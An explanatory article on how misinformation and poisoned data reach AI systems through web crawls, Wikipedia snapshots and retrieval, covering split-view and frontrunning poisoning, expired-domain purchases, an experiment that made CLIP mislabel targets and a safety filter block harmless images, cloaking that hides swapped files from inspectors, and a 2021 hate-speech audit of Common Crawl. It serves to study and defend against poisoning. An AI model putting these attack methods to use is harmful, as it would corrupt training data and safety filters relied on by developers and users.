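# Misinformation in web corpora and Wikipedia: how the sources behind AI systems get contaminated

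## How web pages and Wikipedia articles reach AI systems

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web. The corpora that developers have publicly described often include Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages, and Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Many AI systems also look up web pages while answering. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims regardless of intent, can therefore reach a model through its training or through a page it looks up.

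Common Crawl, a web archive, dates from 2007 and releases a new crawl about once a month. By its own count, the November 2026 release contains 2.2 billion pages. The Mozilla Foundation, in a count that Common Crawl cites, examined 47 large language models from the years 2019 to 2023 and found that developers had used filtered copies of the archive to train at least 64% of them. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words and word fragments) used to train GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. Baack (2024) notes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and later OpenAI built their own crawlers, and that leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their training data. Outsiders can follow the process step by step only in open projects.

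### From a published page to a trained model

Suppose a local history society puts up a page about a bridge and gives the wrong year for its opening. Before the error can enter Common Crawl's data, its crawler, CCBot, has to find the page. CCBot obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and ranks the remaining addresses mainly by their domain's harmonic centrality, a measure of how well other domains link to it. A domain's score is the sum of 1/*d* over all other domains, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from each of them, so a direct link contributes 1 and a path of two links contributes a half. Domains with high scores get more of their pages into each crawl, and the score doesn't take accuracy into account.

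Common Crawl deliberately keeps pages that some people might want to remove. Its director told Baack that these pages could be valuable to others, for instance researchers measuring hate speech, and that users should classify the content themselves. Staff make an exception for spam and intervene when the crawler gets stuck in networks of junk sites.

CCBot stores the server's full response in an archive file that nobody changes afterwards. If the society corrects the year a month later, the old version stays in the old crawl, and the new one enters only when CCBot returns. That can take a while, because CCBot visits slow-changing pages less and less often (Common Crawl, July 2026). A large part of each release comes from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. In August 2026, these addresses supplied 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl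 Archive Now Available* (2026).

Developers then cut the archive down. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a count for nearly every stage of building the model's corpus, Dolma 3. The developers began with 104 crawls, ending on 31 December 2024.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
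| After rule-based and English-language filters | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Before any of this counting, a program extracts the readable text from each page's code and discards menus and other boilerplate. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that the content of automatically placed advertisements never appears in the extracted text, so advertisements are a poor way to influence a model. Rule-based filters then drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A language classifier keeps only English pages, and the bridge page easily passes all of these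 checks.

Removing duplicates reduces a rumour that fifty sites print word for word to a single document, but it can leave all fifty versions in place if each is thoroughly reworded. Among near-copies, the Olmo pipeline keeps the one with the latest crawl date. In the bridge example, the corrected page would therefore replace the one with the error, provided CCBot crawled the correction before the cutoff. The same rule would keep a vandalised page if it were the later version.

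The pages then go through a quality filter, a program that scores them by how much they resemble text the developers consider good. The Olmo developers trained theirs to distinguish instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text. They sorted the pages into 24 topics, each with 20 quality tiers, then dropped the weakest material and repeated the best up to seven times. A clearly written explanation that gets its facts wrong may therefore appear several times in the training data. No program in this process checks a page's facts against another source.

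About one in eighty of the documents counted in the table's first row remains in the last. Much of the loss is duplicates and text in other languages, so the process is less strict than that ratio suggests. Roughly a third of the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication reached the training mix.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts this text better. The model keeps no separate copy of the bridge page that an engineer could find and delete. Graf and colleagues point out that repairing damage from harmful pretraining data may require retraining the model from scratch.

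### Retrieval while the model answers

The society's page can also reach a reader through retrieval, even if the model was never trained on it. When a user asks when the bridge opened, many systems run a search, fetch a few pages and add their text to the model's input, and the model uses that text to compose its answer. The filters in the table don't affect retrieval. The page's influence on the answer depends on whether the search step picks it and how far the model relies on it.

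Web pages can reach AI systems very quickly. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, described a test of this in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain wrote an article on a little-visited personal website that put Germain first in a hot dog eating contest among technology journalists. Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. The subject was a data void, a topic with so little reliable text that an unreliable page dominates the search results.

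Planted pages do not always reach AI answers. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the tools did not pick up most of the other topics the researchers tried. An invented concept has no competing pages, which may explain some of the difference. The results also depend on which sources a tool uses. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT's answers drew on a group of sites posing as local newspapers in contested US House races, while Google's products did not promote them.

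A company that learns of a bad site can block it from its search step so that later answers no longer draw on it. A correction to a page also takes effect the next time the system fetches it. Blocking a site or correcting a page doesn't change what a model has already learned in training.

### Stored copies and lists of addresses

Ready-made datasets come in two forms. Common Crawl and Wikipedia offer stored copies, so everyone who downloads the same release gets the same text. Wikipedia's copies, called snapshots or dumps, contain its articles as they stood at one time. Many captioned image datasets are instead lists of web addresses, and users have to download the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image addresses with a caption for each. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the makers of such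 datasets don't distribute the images because of privacy, copyright and the cost of storing several hundred terabytes.

The list pairs each image's web address with a caption. Users download the images some time after the dataset's maker looked at them, and the image at an address may have changed by then. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve a different image from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The attacker controls the image but not the caption, which is in the published list. The maker can guard against the swap by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Very few datasets included hashes when Carlini and colleagues checked.

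A stored copy prevents this kind of change. The buyer of a lapsed domain can put new pages into future crawls but cannot change what Common Crawl recorded under the previous owner. But a copy can still be contaminated when it is made. If a Wikipedia article is copied before editors undo a bad edit, the edit stays in the snapshot even after it disappears from the live site. Editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random time will probably miss the snapshot. But the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so someone who knows the order can make an edit just before the article is copied, an attack called frontrunning poisoning.

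Freezing a dataset also preserves accidental errors. The Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 dates from March 2023. *SwaFlow*, a November 2026 study of an experimental type of language model, still used that corpus. A false sentence that appeared in Wikipedia for a few minutes in early 2023 could therefore have been used to train a model more than three and a half years after an editor removed it.

### Wikipedia's influence beyond its size

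Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen to a tiny fraction. It supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential language model that Google released in 2018. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 6.67 million of 9.97 billion documents, or 0.067%, and 0.04% of the tokens in the final mix. The Dolma 3 figures leave out the Wikipedia pages that Common Crawl collects. Baack reports that Wikipedia is always among Common Crawl's top domains, although the archive holds only some of its articles.

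Wikipedia plays a larger role in a modern training pipeline than its share of the main training run suggests. After that run, the Olmo developers gave their model a shorter second round of training on 100 billion tokens of selected material. They had another language model write questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages, which made up 3% of this round, or 3 billion tokens. The first round had included only 2.5 billion tokens of plain encyclopedia text. If a Wikipedia article contains a wrong date, the model can be trained on that date as the correct answer to a question.

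Developers have also used Wikipedia as a standard for judging other web pages. Baack lists it as a typical reference text for quality filters. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) describes a popular variant in which developers train a small language model on a source such as Wikipedia, then compute each web page's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the page's words. Low perplexity means that a page reads like an encyclopedia, not that it is true, so an invented battle described in sober encyclopedic prose should score well. The practice is no longer universal; *Olmo 3*, for example, describes a chat-based filter.

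Wikipedia is also used to test models. SQuAD and Natural Questions, two standard benchmarks in the Olmo evaluations, take their answers from Wikipedia articles. If an article was wrong when the benchmark's makers used it, a model that gives the true answer loses a point. Wikipedia is also a common source for retrieval, so a live article can directly shape a model's answers, even if the model was trained on a copy of Wikipedia that is years old.

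### Kinds of contamination

The history society's wrong year for the bridge is an accidental error. Nobody meant to deceive, and a reader with the right reference book could correct it. Undesirable content is material that developers do not want a model to learn from, whether or not it makes any false claim. It includes the hate speech and pornography that Luccioni and Viviano found in Common Crawl. Removing all of it would not correct the bridge's date.

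Deliberate misinformation, or disinformation, aims to mislead people. The sites in Huo's report fit this description at least in how they present themselves, since they pose as local newspapers. A crawler can collect them even if their makers never thought about AI. Data poisoning, by contrast, targets the training process. For example, someone might run a program that posts comments, true or false, praising one carmaker over its rival across thousands of websites, so that a future model will favour that carmaker.

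One page can fall under several of these headings, and its text often doesn't reveal what its author intended. The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Editors can correct honest errors, and a blocklist can exclude a known propaganda site. A file hash can reveal a swapped image without anyone having to judge what it shows.

### Three questions for each case

For any of these, it helps to ask separately whether the material is in the source, whether it survives into a training set, and whether it changes what the model says. Graf and colleagues build their study of planted comments along these lines. They write the chance that a planted text ends up in a training set as a product:

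P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first factor is the chance that an attacker can place text on a page, the second is the chance that the text comes through crawling and extraction, and the third is the chance that it gets past the filters. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor is enough to defeat the attempt, as happened with the advertisements. The formula covers only the chance that the text is included. To measure its effect on behaviour, Graf and colleagues had to train models on known amounts of planted text and compare the models' preferences.

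Most evidence bears on only one of three questions: whether a false claim appears in a source, whether it gets through filtering into the training data, and whether the model repeats it. A count of propaganda pages in Common Crawl doesn't show how many of them a developer's filters would remove. A chatbot that makes a false claim may have taken it from a source or made it up, and unless the investigators turned retrieval off, the answer alone doesn't show whether training played a part. When a system retrieves pages, the second question becomes whether the search step selects the page.

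## Expired domains that datasets and readers still trust

Web domains are leased. When a holder stops paying, most registries allow a recovery period, after which anyone may register the name. Holders often lose domains by accident. Infoblox, a network security company, cites missed renewal notices, forgotten email accounts and mergers that leave nobody responsible. Infoblox itself lost a domain it used internally. The new owner wanted $40,000 to return it, and the asking price has since risen above $52,000.

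Some companies track domains that are about to lapse and try to register them the moment they become available. Several registrars, the companies that sell domain registrations, auction expiring names before they reach the open market. In the first half of 2026, Infoblox counted around 65,000 re-registrations a day, about a fifth of the new registrations it observed. The count is rough, because many national registries don't publish creation dates, and Infoblox could not work out how many of the names went into active use.

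*Used domain names are valuable*, an article by SIDN, the registry for the Dutch .nl domain, lists what buyers of old domain names pay for: links from other websites, a good standing with search engines, and email still meant for the previous owner. SIDN considers the trade legitimate and usually honest; a start-up, for example, may want the visitors. If the domain also appears in a training dataset, everyone who later downloads the dataset will request the domain's files from the buyer's server.

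### What a small budget could buy

Someone who buys an expired domain can use it for split-view poisoning. The buyer does not need to know when a download will happen, because the planted file can stay at the address for as long as the registration lasts. But the dataset's list of addresses and captions is fixed, so the buyer has to pick domains whose existing captions suit the purpose.

To find out how many expired domains were for sale, Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets: three lists of faces labelled with people's names and seven lists of captioned pictures. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups found no such name. An expired domain counted as buyable if at least one registrar offered it in August. They left out names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because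 buying from squatters is often slow and expensive.

Expired domains hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images, depending on the dataset. The highest share was in PubFig, a face dataset and one of the three oldest in the study. In LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images, the share was 0.71%, or nearly three million images. Some of these domains were expensive or not for sale, so the researchers ranked the buyable ones by images per dollar and estimated that someone with a modest budget could control between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset. (Versions of the paper give the budget as either $1,000 or $10,000.) At August 2022 prices, controlling 0.01% of a dataset cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

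Older lists tend to be more exposed because their domains keep expiring while the lists stay the same, but new lists aren't safe either. COYO-700M, another list of captioned images, came out on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way. On the same day, the researchers found that a buyer could gain control of 0.15% of its images for under $10,000. Collecting the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire before publication.

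Dead links are far more common than lapsed domains. Replying to a complaint by liorf95 in *From a first check at least several thousands of the image URLs*, a member of LAION guessed that about 20% of the dataset had disappeared, possibly more. Many of these links are on domains that a stranger cannot buy, because the owners still pay for them and have only deleted a file or reorganised the site.

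### Who was still downloading

A takeover affects only people who download the images afterwards, and it wasn't obvious that anyone still downloaded them from the listed URLs. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset, choosing the three available domains with the most images and three others at random. They logged every request to these domains for six months from August 2022. Their server answered each image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a planted file. On the home pages, they offered to return the domains to their former owners, but no one asked for one back.

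About 15 million requests arrived each month, including visits from ordinary web crawlers. To pick out real dataset downloads, the researchers set two conditions for each internet address that contacted them. Within some span of time it had to fetch at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, with at least one from each of the six. At least half of everything it requested from those domains also had to be on the dataset's list. The effect on CC3M, Google's list of about 3.3 million captioned images, shows which condition mattered:

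| Condition applied to CC3M traffic | Internet addresses | Image requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,401 | 51,000 |
| At least half of requests on the list | 2,007 | 43,000 |
| At least 90% of listed images fetched | 70 | 32,000 |
| Both | 64 | 28,000 |

Most visitors requested only a few images. A small group requested nearly all of them, which is hard to explain unless they were downloading the dataset. The order of the requests also suggests this. Conceptual 12M, a larger Google list, has its addresses in random order, yet many visitors requested them in that same order from first to last, some in a few hours and others over several weeks.

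The researchers counted more than 800 downloads across the ten datasets that a malicious owner could have poisoned. Even the least popular dataset had three a month. The true number may be higher, because the method assumes that each download comes from a single internet address, while large jobs often run on many machines. However, the logs don't show what the downloaders did with their copies, including whether they trained models on them. The largest lists had fewer complete downloads than some smaller ones, since people mostly take subsets from them.

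### Looking for attacks that had already happened

Someone could have been exploiting expired domains for years, so Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. For CC3M, they could compare current images with the original files. Among domains hosting more than ten of the dataset's images, a comparison by visual similarity found one suspicious domain, owned by a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. An exact comparison of files flagged two more domains, but both still had the same owners. Their registrations had lapsed temporarily, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

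The squatter's purchase shows that an expired domain can contaminate a dataset even when nobody is attacking it. Anyone who downloaded CC3M after the purchase would have paired the squatter's advertisement with captions written for other pictures.

For LAION-400M, the researchers had only numerical summaries of the original images, so they could not make an exact comparison. Judging by these summaries, 183 million images had changed by August 2022, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers checked a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that appeared malicious. This is decent evidence against a large, crude attack but much weaker evidence against a small one, because nobody inspected most of the domains with changed images. Neither search covers the years since 2022.

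### Training on the swapped images

Owning an expired domain helps an attacker only if the swapped images change the model. Earlier poisoning experiments used datasets of about three million images and let the attacker write the captions too. Carlini and colleagues tested a harder case, using a dataset more than a hundred times larger and leaving every caption unchanged.

They trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text. CLIP turns a picture *I* into a list of numbers *f*(*I*) and a piece of text *c* into another list *g*(*c*). Training pushes the two lists closer together when the picture and text belong to the same pair. To classify a picture, a user picks the class name *c* with the highest similarity, cos(*f*(*I*), *g*(*c*)).

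One goal was to make the model mislabel a particular picture. For the label "apple", for example, the researchers found 1,000 listings that had the word in their captions and images hosted on buyable domains. They replaced all 1,000 images with the same unrelated picture, so the model was repeatedly trained on that picture with captions mentioning apples. They did this for ten labels, using domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total. The attack worked for 60% of the targets.

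The other goal was to make a safety filter block a harmless picture. The filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, uses CLIP to measure how close a picture is to a list of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts. For each of ten harmless pictures, the researchers replaced 1,000 images whose listings LAION-400M had marked as unsafe with that picture. The attack worked for at least 90% of the harmless pictures.

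Each target needed 1,000 swapped images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. But all the targets went into one training run, so the model saw about 20,000 swapped images, or 0.005%. The success rates are rough because they come from one trained model and ten targets for each goal. The researchers also swapped the images in their own copy of the dataset, so every planted image was certain to arrive. In a real attack, some downloads would fail and some developers would filter the images before training. The damage is narrow, since the model mislabels a chosen picture while the rest of its behaviour need not change noticeably. The experiment doesn't show that swapped images can teach a model a false claim about the world.

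### Checking files against hashes

Hashes protect a dataset only if the downloader computes the hash of each file it receives, using the same function as the dataset's maker, such as SHA-256, and discards any file whose hash doesn't match the one listed. No practical attack can produce a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a domain's new owner can make an image disappear from the dataset but cannot replace it.

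Unfortunately, an image's hash also changes when a website recompresses it, crops it or uploads a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues measured how often hashes changed, using a copy of CC3M downloaded in 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online, though probably almost all of them had changed for innocent reasons.

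A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to a picture because it gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. But it offers little protection against a deliberate attack, since an attacker can adjust a planted picture until its fingerprint matches. Checking cryptographic hashes avoids this weakness but discards most of an old dataset. The makers of LAION-400M added cryptographic hashes after hearing about the attack, but made using them optional. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one.

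The ten datasets now differ a good deal in what they offer, and CommonPool, a newer and larger list, has joined them:

| Dataset | Published fingerprints |
|---|---|
| CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256, added after the researchers' warning |
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Cryptographic hashes, which most download scripts ignored |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash only |
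| VGG Face | None when the study appeared |
| CommonPool | SHA-256 for each image |

CommonPool contains 12.8 billion image URLs with their captions, but not the images themselves. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes the dataset's SHA-256 column as a safeguard against data poisoning. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants the images has to scrape them from the web. The protection therefore depends on what happens during that scrape.

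The scrape usually runs on img2dataset, a free program whose signature appeared in 77% of the traffic to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added hash checking to it. According to the *img2dataset* page on PyPI for version 1.47.0, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of each image by default and stores it with the download. It compares that hash with the published one only if the user turns the comparison on, which the page suggests for people who want to be "extra safe". Someone who installs the program in 2026 and keeps the default settings can therefore download a dataset that has published hashes without checking the images against them. A dataset's own download script can change the setting, but the user would have to read the script to find out.

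*Theia* (July 2026), a paper about building a captioned version of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident photographs, describes a custom downloader designed to keep out corrupted files. It saves each picture under a temporary name and renames it only when the whole file has arrived. This catches interrupted downloads and error pages served in place of images. When an address fails permanently, the program draws another from the 1.7 million that remain. These checks are useful, but they only establish that a file is complete, so they would accept a complete photograph of something else served by a domain's new owner.

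Adding hashes to an old list doesn't protect against changes made before the hashes were computed. If a list was published in 2021 and its hashes were computed in 2023, a file that a domain's new owner had replaced in between would still pass the check.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy correctly objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no flaw in the checks themselves. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without them since the first version of the paper. Their reply matters more than the objection to anyone deciding whether to trust a downloaded dataset.

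### What a lapsed domain can do to Common Crawl

Common Crawl's stored copies protect text from split-view poisoning, but not the images that accompanied it. CommonPool's image addresses and descriptions came from those copies, but the images had to be downloaded from the live web. A photograph can therefore change while its archived description stays the same.

Someone who buys an expired domain can get content into new crawls. The links that give a domain its priority with the crawler remain after the registration lapses, and until other sites remove them, the buyer should inherit much of that priority. Blocklists are unlikely to include a domain with a clean past.

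Removing duplicates might even favour an altered page over the original. Suppose someone buys a lapsed domain, restores the old website and changes a few sentences. A pipeline that keeps the most recently crawled of several near-copies, as the Olmo developers' does, would keep the altered page and drop the original if both were in the crawls it used. This follows from the rule, but nobody has reported it happening.

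Hashes don't help here, because web pages legitimately change and a crawler has no trusted original to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could accept content only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to buy or compromise many of them. But this rule would also exclude a lot of ordinary knowledge that appears on only a few sites. The history society in the earlier example may well be the only source for the year its bridge opened.

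### Journals that lost their addresses

People were taking over trusted domains, including those of academic journals, long before training data became a concern. A fraudulent publisher registers a journal's expired domain, copies the journal's website and invites researchers to publish for a fee. Many researchers check that a journal is genuine by looking it up in a major index and following the link. If the index still lists the old address, the link takes them to the fraudulent site.

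Abalkina described several such cases in *Three journals' web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions*, written for Retraction Watch, a site that reports on unreliable research. The domain of the *Russian Law Journal* expired at the end of 2022, and an imitation was online by January 2023. The Master Journal List, run by the data company Clarivate, kept linking to it. Web of Science, Clarivate's index of research papers, listed 59 papers from the journal for 2022 and 2023, although the real journal had stopped publishing in 2021. Abalkina thinks all 59 may be the hijackers' work.

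The domain of the *Journal of Academic Leadership* was on sale for $3,000 in December 2021 and had sold by March 2022. Scopus, another large index, listed the compromised link and later removed it. In the third case, involving the journal *Lampyrid*, the Master Journal List again linked to the impostor site.

A paper in a cloned journal isn't necessarily false, but the real journal's editors never assessed it. For a training set, the *Russian Law Journal* is the most worrying example, because the fraud passed from a website into a curated index. A developer who used that index to choose reliable papers could have included the hijackers' papers under the real journal's name. Abalkina's account, which concerns indexes and authors, gives no evidence that any of the 59 papers reached a training set.

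### Buyers with larger budgets

Infoblox's *7 million in expired domains fuel a streaming empire* (August 2026) describes much larger purchases by a group that the company calls Sable Squirrel. The group controls more than 10,000 domains and uses most of them for illegal football streams that draw viewers towards gambling sites. Many are cheap new names resembling its own brands, but others once belonged to newspapers, charities, universities and government campaigns. Among these older domains are the former addresses of a long-running policy blog, a Brazilian community bank and a General Electric health initiative.

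Infoblox found prices for about 160 expired domains, for which the group had paid more than $430,000 in total. From this it estimates that the group spent over $7 million on expired domains. That is a large extrapolation, and it would be too high if Infoblox found prices mainly for the more expensive purchases. How soon the domains went live after purchase is better documented. Among those whose history Infoblox could trace, 24% went live on the day of purchase and 94% within two weeks, so reviewing an index or blocklist once a year would be far too slow.

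None of this shows an effect on a training set, and the group appears to be seeking viewers and gamblers. Its pages could still enter a crawl under the name of a charity or newspaper. Much of the operation is in Vietnamese, so the English-language filter described in *Olmo 3* should remove many of its pages, but it would not protect a corpus that included Vietnamese.

One smaller purchase closely resembles split-view poisoning. Large media websites had links in their pages that loaded files from a company's content-delivery domain. The domain expired after the company was taken over, and for years the links returned nothing. In February 2026 another group bought the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware. The media companies' pages had not changed and were still requesting files from the domain.

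These buyers can also show different things to different visitors. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes a group that sends its malicious script only when a request matches the exact address left behind on a hacked page. Any other request gets a harmless graphics library. Another group shows the original page if it detects an automated scanner. Someone poisoning a dataset could use the same method. In the monitoring study, img2dataset's requests identified it as a version of Firefox outdated since early 2020, which would have let an attacker recognise most dataset downloads and send everyone else the expected picture. An inspector using an ordinary browser would have found nothing wrong, but comparing hashes during the download would still have caught the swap.

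Former owners can prevent much of this by keeping the domain. SIDN advises organisations to check whether a domain still receives visitors, links or email before giving it up, and to consider keeping it, redirecting it or passing it to someone reliable. The advice is sensible, but organisations that follow it have to keep paying for domains they no longer use, and a company that has closed cannot follow it.

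### Abandoned corners of working websites

An organisation can renew its main domain and still lose control of a subdomain, such as events.example.org. Organisations often set up subdomains for a conference or campaign and then forget them. If the subdomain's address record still points to an outside hosting service after the organisation has closed its account there, a stranger may be able to claim the vacant space and publish pages under the organisation's name without buying a domain.

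In June 2025, 404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?* traced one spam operation across subdomains of Nvidia, Stanford University, the broadcaster NPR, the American Council on Education and the US government's vaccines.gov. The Nvidia subdomain alone held more than 62,000 AI-generated articles, from pornographic game lists to recommendations for restaurants and eyelash salons, only some of which existed. The article describes the subdomains as apparently abandoned but does not establish how the spammers got in. Nvidia's subdomain went offline less than two hours after the reporter contacted the company.

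At least one false claim reached an AI answer. A search for "Thumpers Cat Cafe" in Portland returned a page on the University of California, Riverside website. The page no longer loaded, but Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, still described the invented café as a popular place to have a drink and meet adoptable cats. It also included details about a real cat café in Buffalo, New York, and a false reopening date. The invented café evidently came from the spam, but the system itself seems to have confused it with the one in Buffalo.

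This evidence is about retrieval and comes from only one search. 404 Media did not report any effect on a training set. But a crawl that captured the articles before they were removed would still contain them, under the address of a university or a government health site. A filter that accepted pages from trusted domains would have let them in.

### References on Wikipedia that now lead elsewhere

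Wikipedia's articles cite millions of web pages, and those pages sit on leased domains too. Editors call a reference link "usurped" when its domain has passed to an unrelated owner, typically one promoting gambling or running ads. The cited page may have been good when an editor added it. Usurped links are harder to spot than dead ones because the address still works, so a program that looks for error messages will miss them. Somebody has to notice that the page no longer has anything to do with the article.

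Wikipedia editors usually repair these citations with an archived copy of the page, most often from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. They add the copy's address and date to the citation and set its "url-status" field to "usurped", so that readers see a link to the archived page and not to the live one. When a domain with many citations changes hands, editors can ask a bot operator to make the change throughout Wikipedia. If nobody archived the page, they have to find another source for the claim or consider removing it.

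When an editor labels a cited address "usurped", Wikipedia hides it from readers, but the address stays in the article's code because the citation template still requires it. Wikipedia snapshots therefore contain usurped addresses even where editors have handled them properly. This should hardly matter for a language model trained on the article's prose, since the takeover changes the linked page and not the article's text. It is riskier for a program that collects the pages Wikipedia cites, on the assumption that editors have vetted them, or for an AI system that follows a footnote to check a fact. To avoid the new owner's page, either would have to read the label and use the archived copy. The existence of these links is not evidence that any training set included the new owners' pages.

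## The 2021 audit of Common Crawl and what filtering removed

Most unwanted pages get into a web crawl simply because somebody publishes them and the crawler collects them. In 2021, Luccioni and Viviano made an early attempt to measure how much of Common Crawl consists of such pages, searching for hate speech and sexually explicit text. They did not measure misinformation, and their percentages can't be used to work out how many pages contain false claims, though people often cite their paper in discussions of the subject.

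### Counting hate speech and sexual content

The crawl of November and December 2020 contained 2.6 billion pages. Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1% of its files, leaving 5,835,339 pages after language filtering. Sampling error is very small with that many pages, so the main uncertainty is whether their programs identified hate speech correctly.

The audit compared three methods of detecting hate speech. The simplest flags any page with at least three terms from Hatebase, a collection of hateful words and phrases. HateSonar, a statistical classifier trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, relies on hand-designed features, such as the grammatical pattern of a phrase. DELIMIT, a version of BERT trained on Twitter and Reddit posts, learns its own features. The word list flagged 6.38% of the pages, DELIMIT 5.24% and HateSonar 4.02%.

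The programs often flagged different pages, even though their rates were similar. When Luccioni and Viviano read samples, they found that the word list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. Each program found clear hate speech that the others missed, so the true share could be higher than any of the three rates.

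The true figure could also be lower, because of false positives. Almost 18% of the pages contained at least one term from the hate list, so Luccioni and Viviano required three. But a history of segregation or a report on a hate-crime trial could easily contain that many. They acknowledge that word lists produce many false positives but give no error rate for any of the programs on web pages. If DELIMIT wrongly flagged just 3% of harmless pages, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 5.24% of pages it flagged. Both classifiers also learned from social media posts, and Luccioni and Viviano say that such models need to improve before they work reliably on Common Crawl.

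The researchers found no trained classifier for sexual content to use as a comparison, so they relied on a list of terms from adult websites. At least one term appeared on 2.36% of pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%. The last figure is probably the best guide to the amount of pornography, since a medical page or a film review may well contain one or two of the terms.

### Filtering by perplexity

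Luccioni and Viviano also tested whether perplexity filtering, which favours pages that read like Wikipedia, would have removed these pages. The filter's language model gives each word on a page a probability, based on the words before it. For a text of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a model gives the four words of "It opened in 1931", a sentence about a bridge, probabilities of 1/10, 1/10, 1/2 and 1/50. The product is 1/10,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely words. A jumble of search keywords, each with a probability of 1/1,000, would score 1,000. If the bridge really opened in 1913 and the model has no information about it, the model may well give "1913" the same probability of 1/50,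 and the true and false sentences would then get the same score.

Luccioni and Viviano scored every page in their sample and sorted the pages into equal thirds. They published percentages for the whole sample, the best third and the worst third. The figures for the middle third follow by subtraction:

| Pages flagged for | Whole sample | Best third | Middle third (calculated) | Worst third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
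| 3 or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 0.6% | 3.11% |
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 0.1% | 1.98% |
| 3 or more hateful terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 4.7% | 8.26% |
| Hate speech (HateSonar) | 4.02% | 3.47% | 3.5% | 5.09% |
| Hate speech (DELIMIT) | 5.24% | 5.77% | 4.3% | 5.66% |

Keeping only the best third would remove most of the sexual content but hardly change the share of pages with hateful terms. DELIMIT even flagged a larger share of pages in the best third than in the whole sample. The middle third contained less hate speech than the best third by two of the three measures.

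There are two plausible reasons. Encyclopedic articles and news reports about racism score well because they resemble Wikipedia, but the detectors wrongly flag them because they quote hateful terms. Racist arguments can also score well when they are written in formal, grammatical prose, and in that case the filter has failed. The table doesn't show how much each contributes.

The filter's inventors had not used it to delete pages, because they thought some low-scoring text could still be useful. Later work by other researchers, *Perplexed by Quality* (2022), describes a perplexity-based method for detecting adult and harmful text in several languages.

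### Where the figure of 300,000 documents comes from

In their review of earlier research, Luccioni and Viviano write that Common Crawl contains over 300,000 documents from unreliable news sites and banned Reddit pages. However, the count comes from two other collections of text, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues examined in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020).

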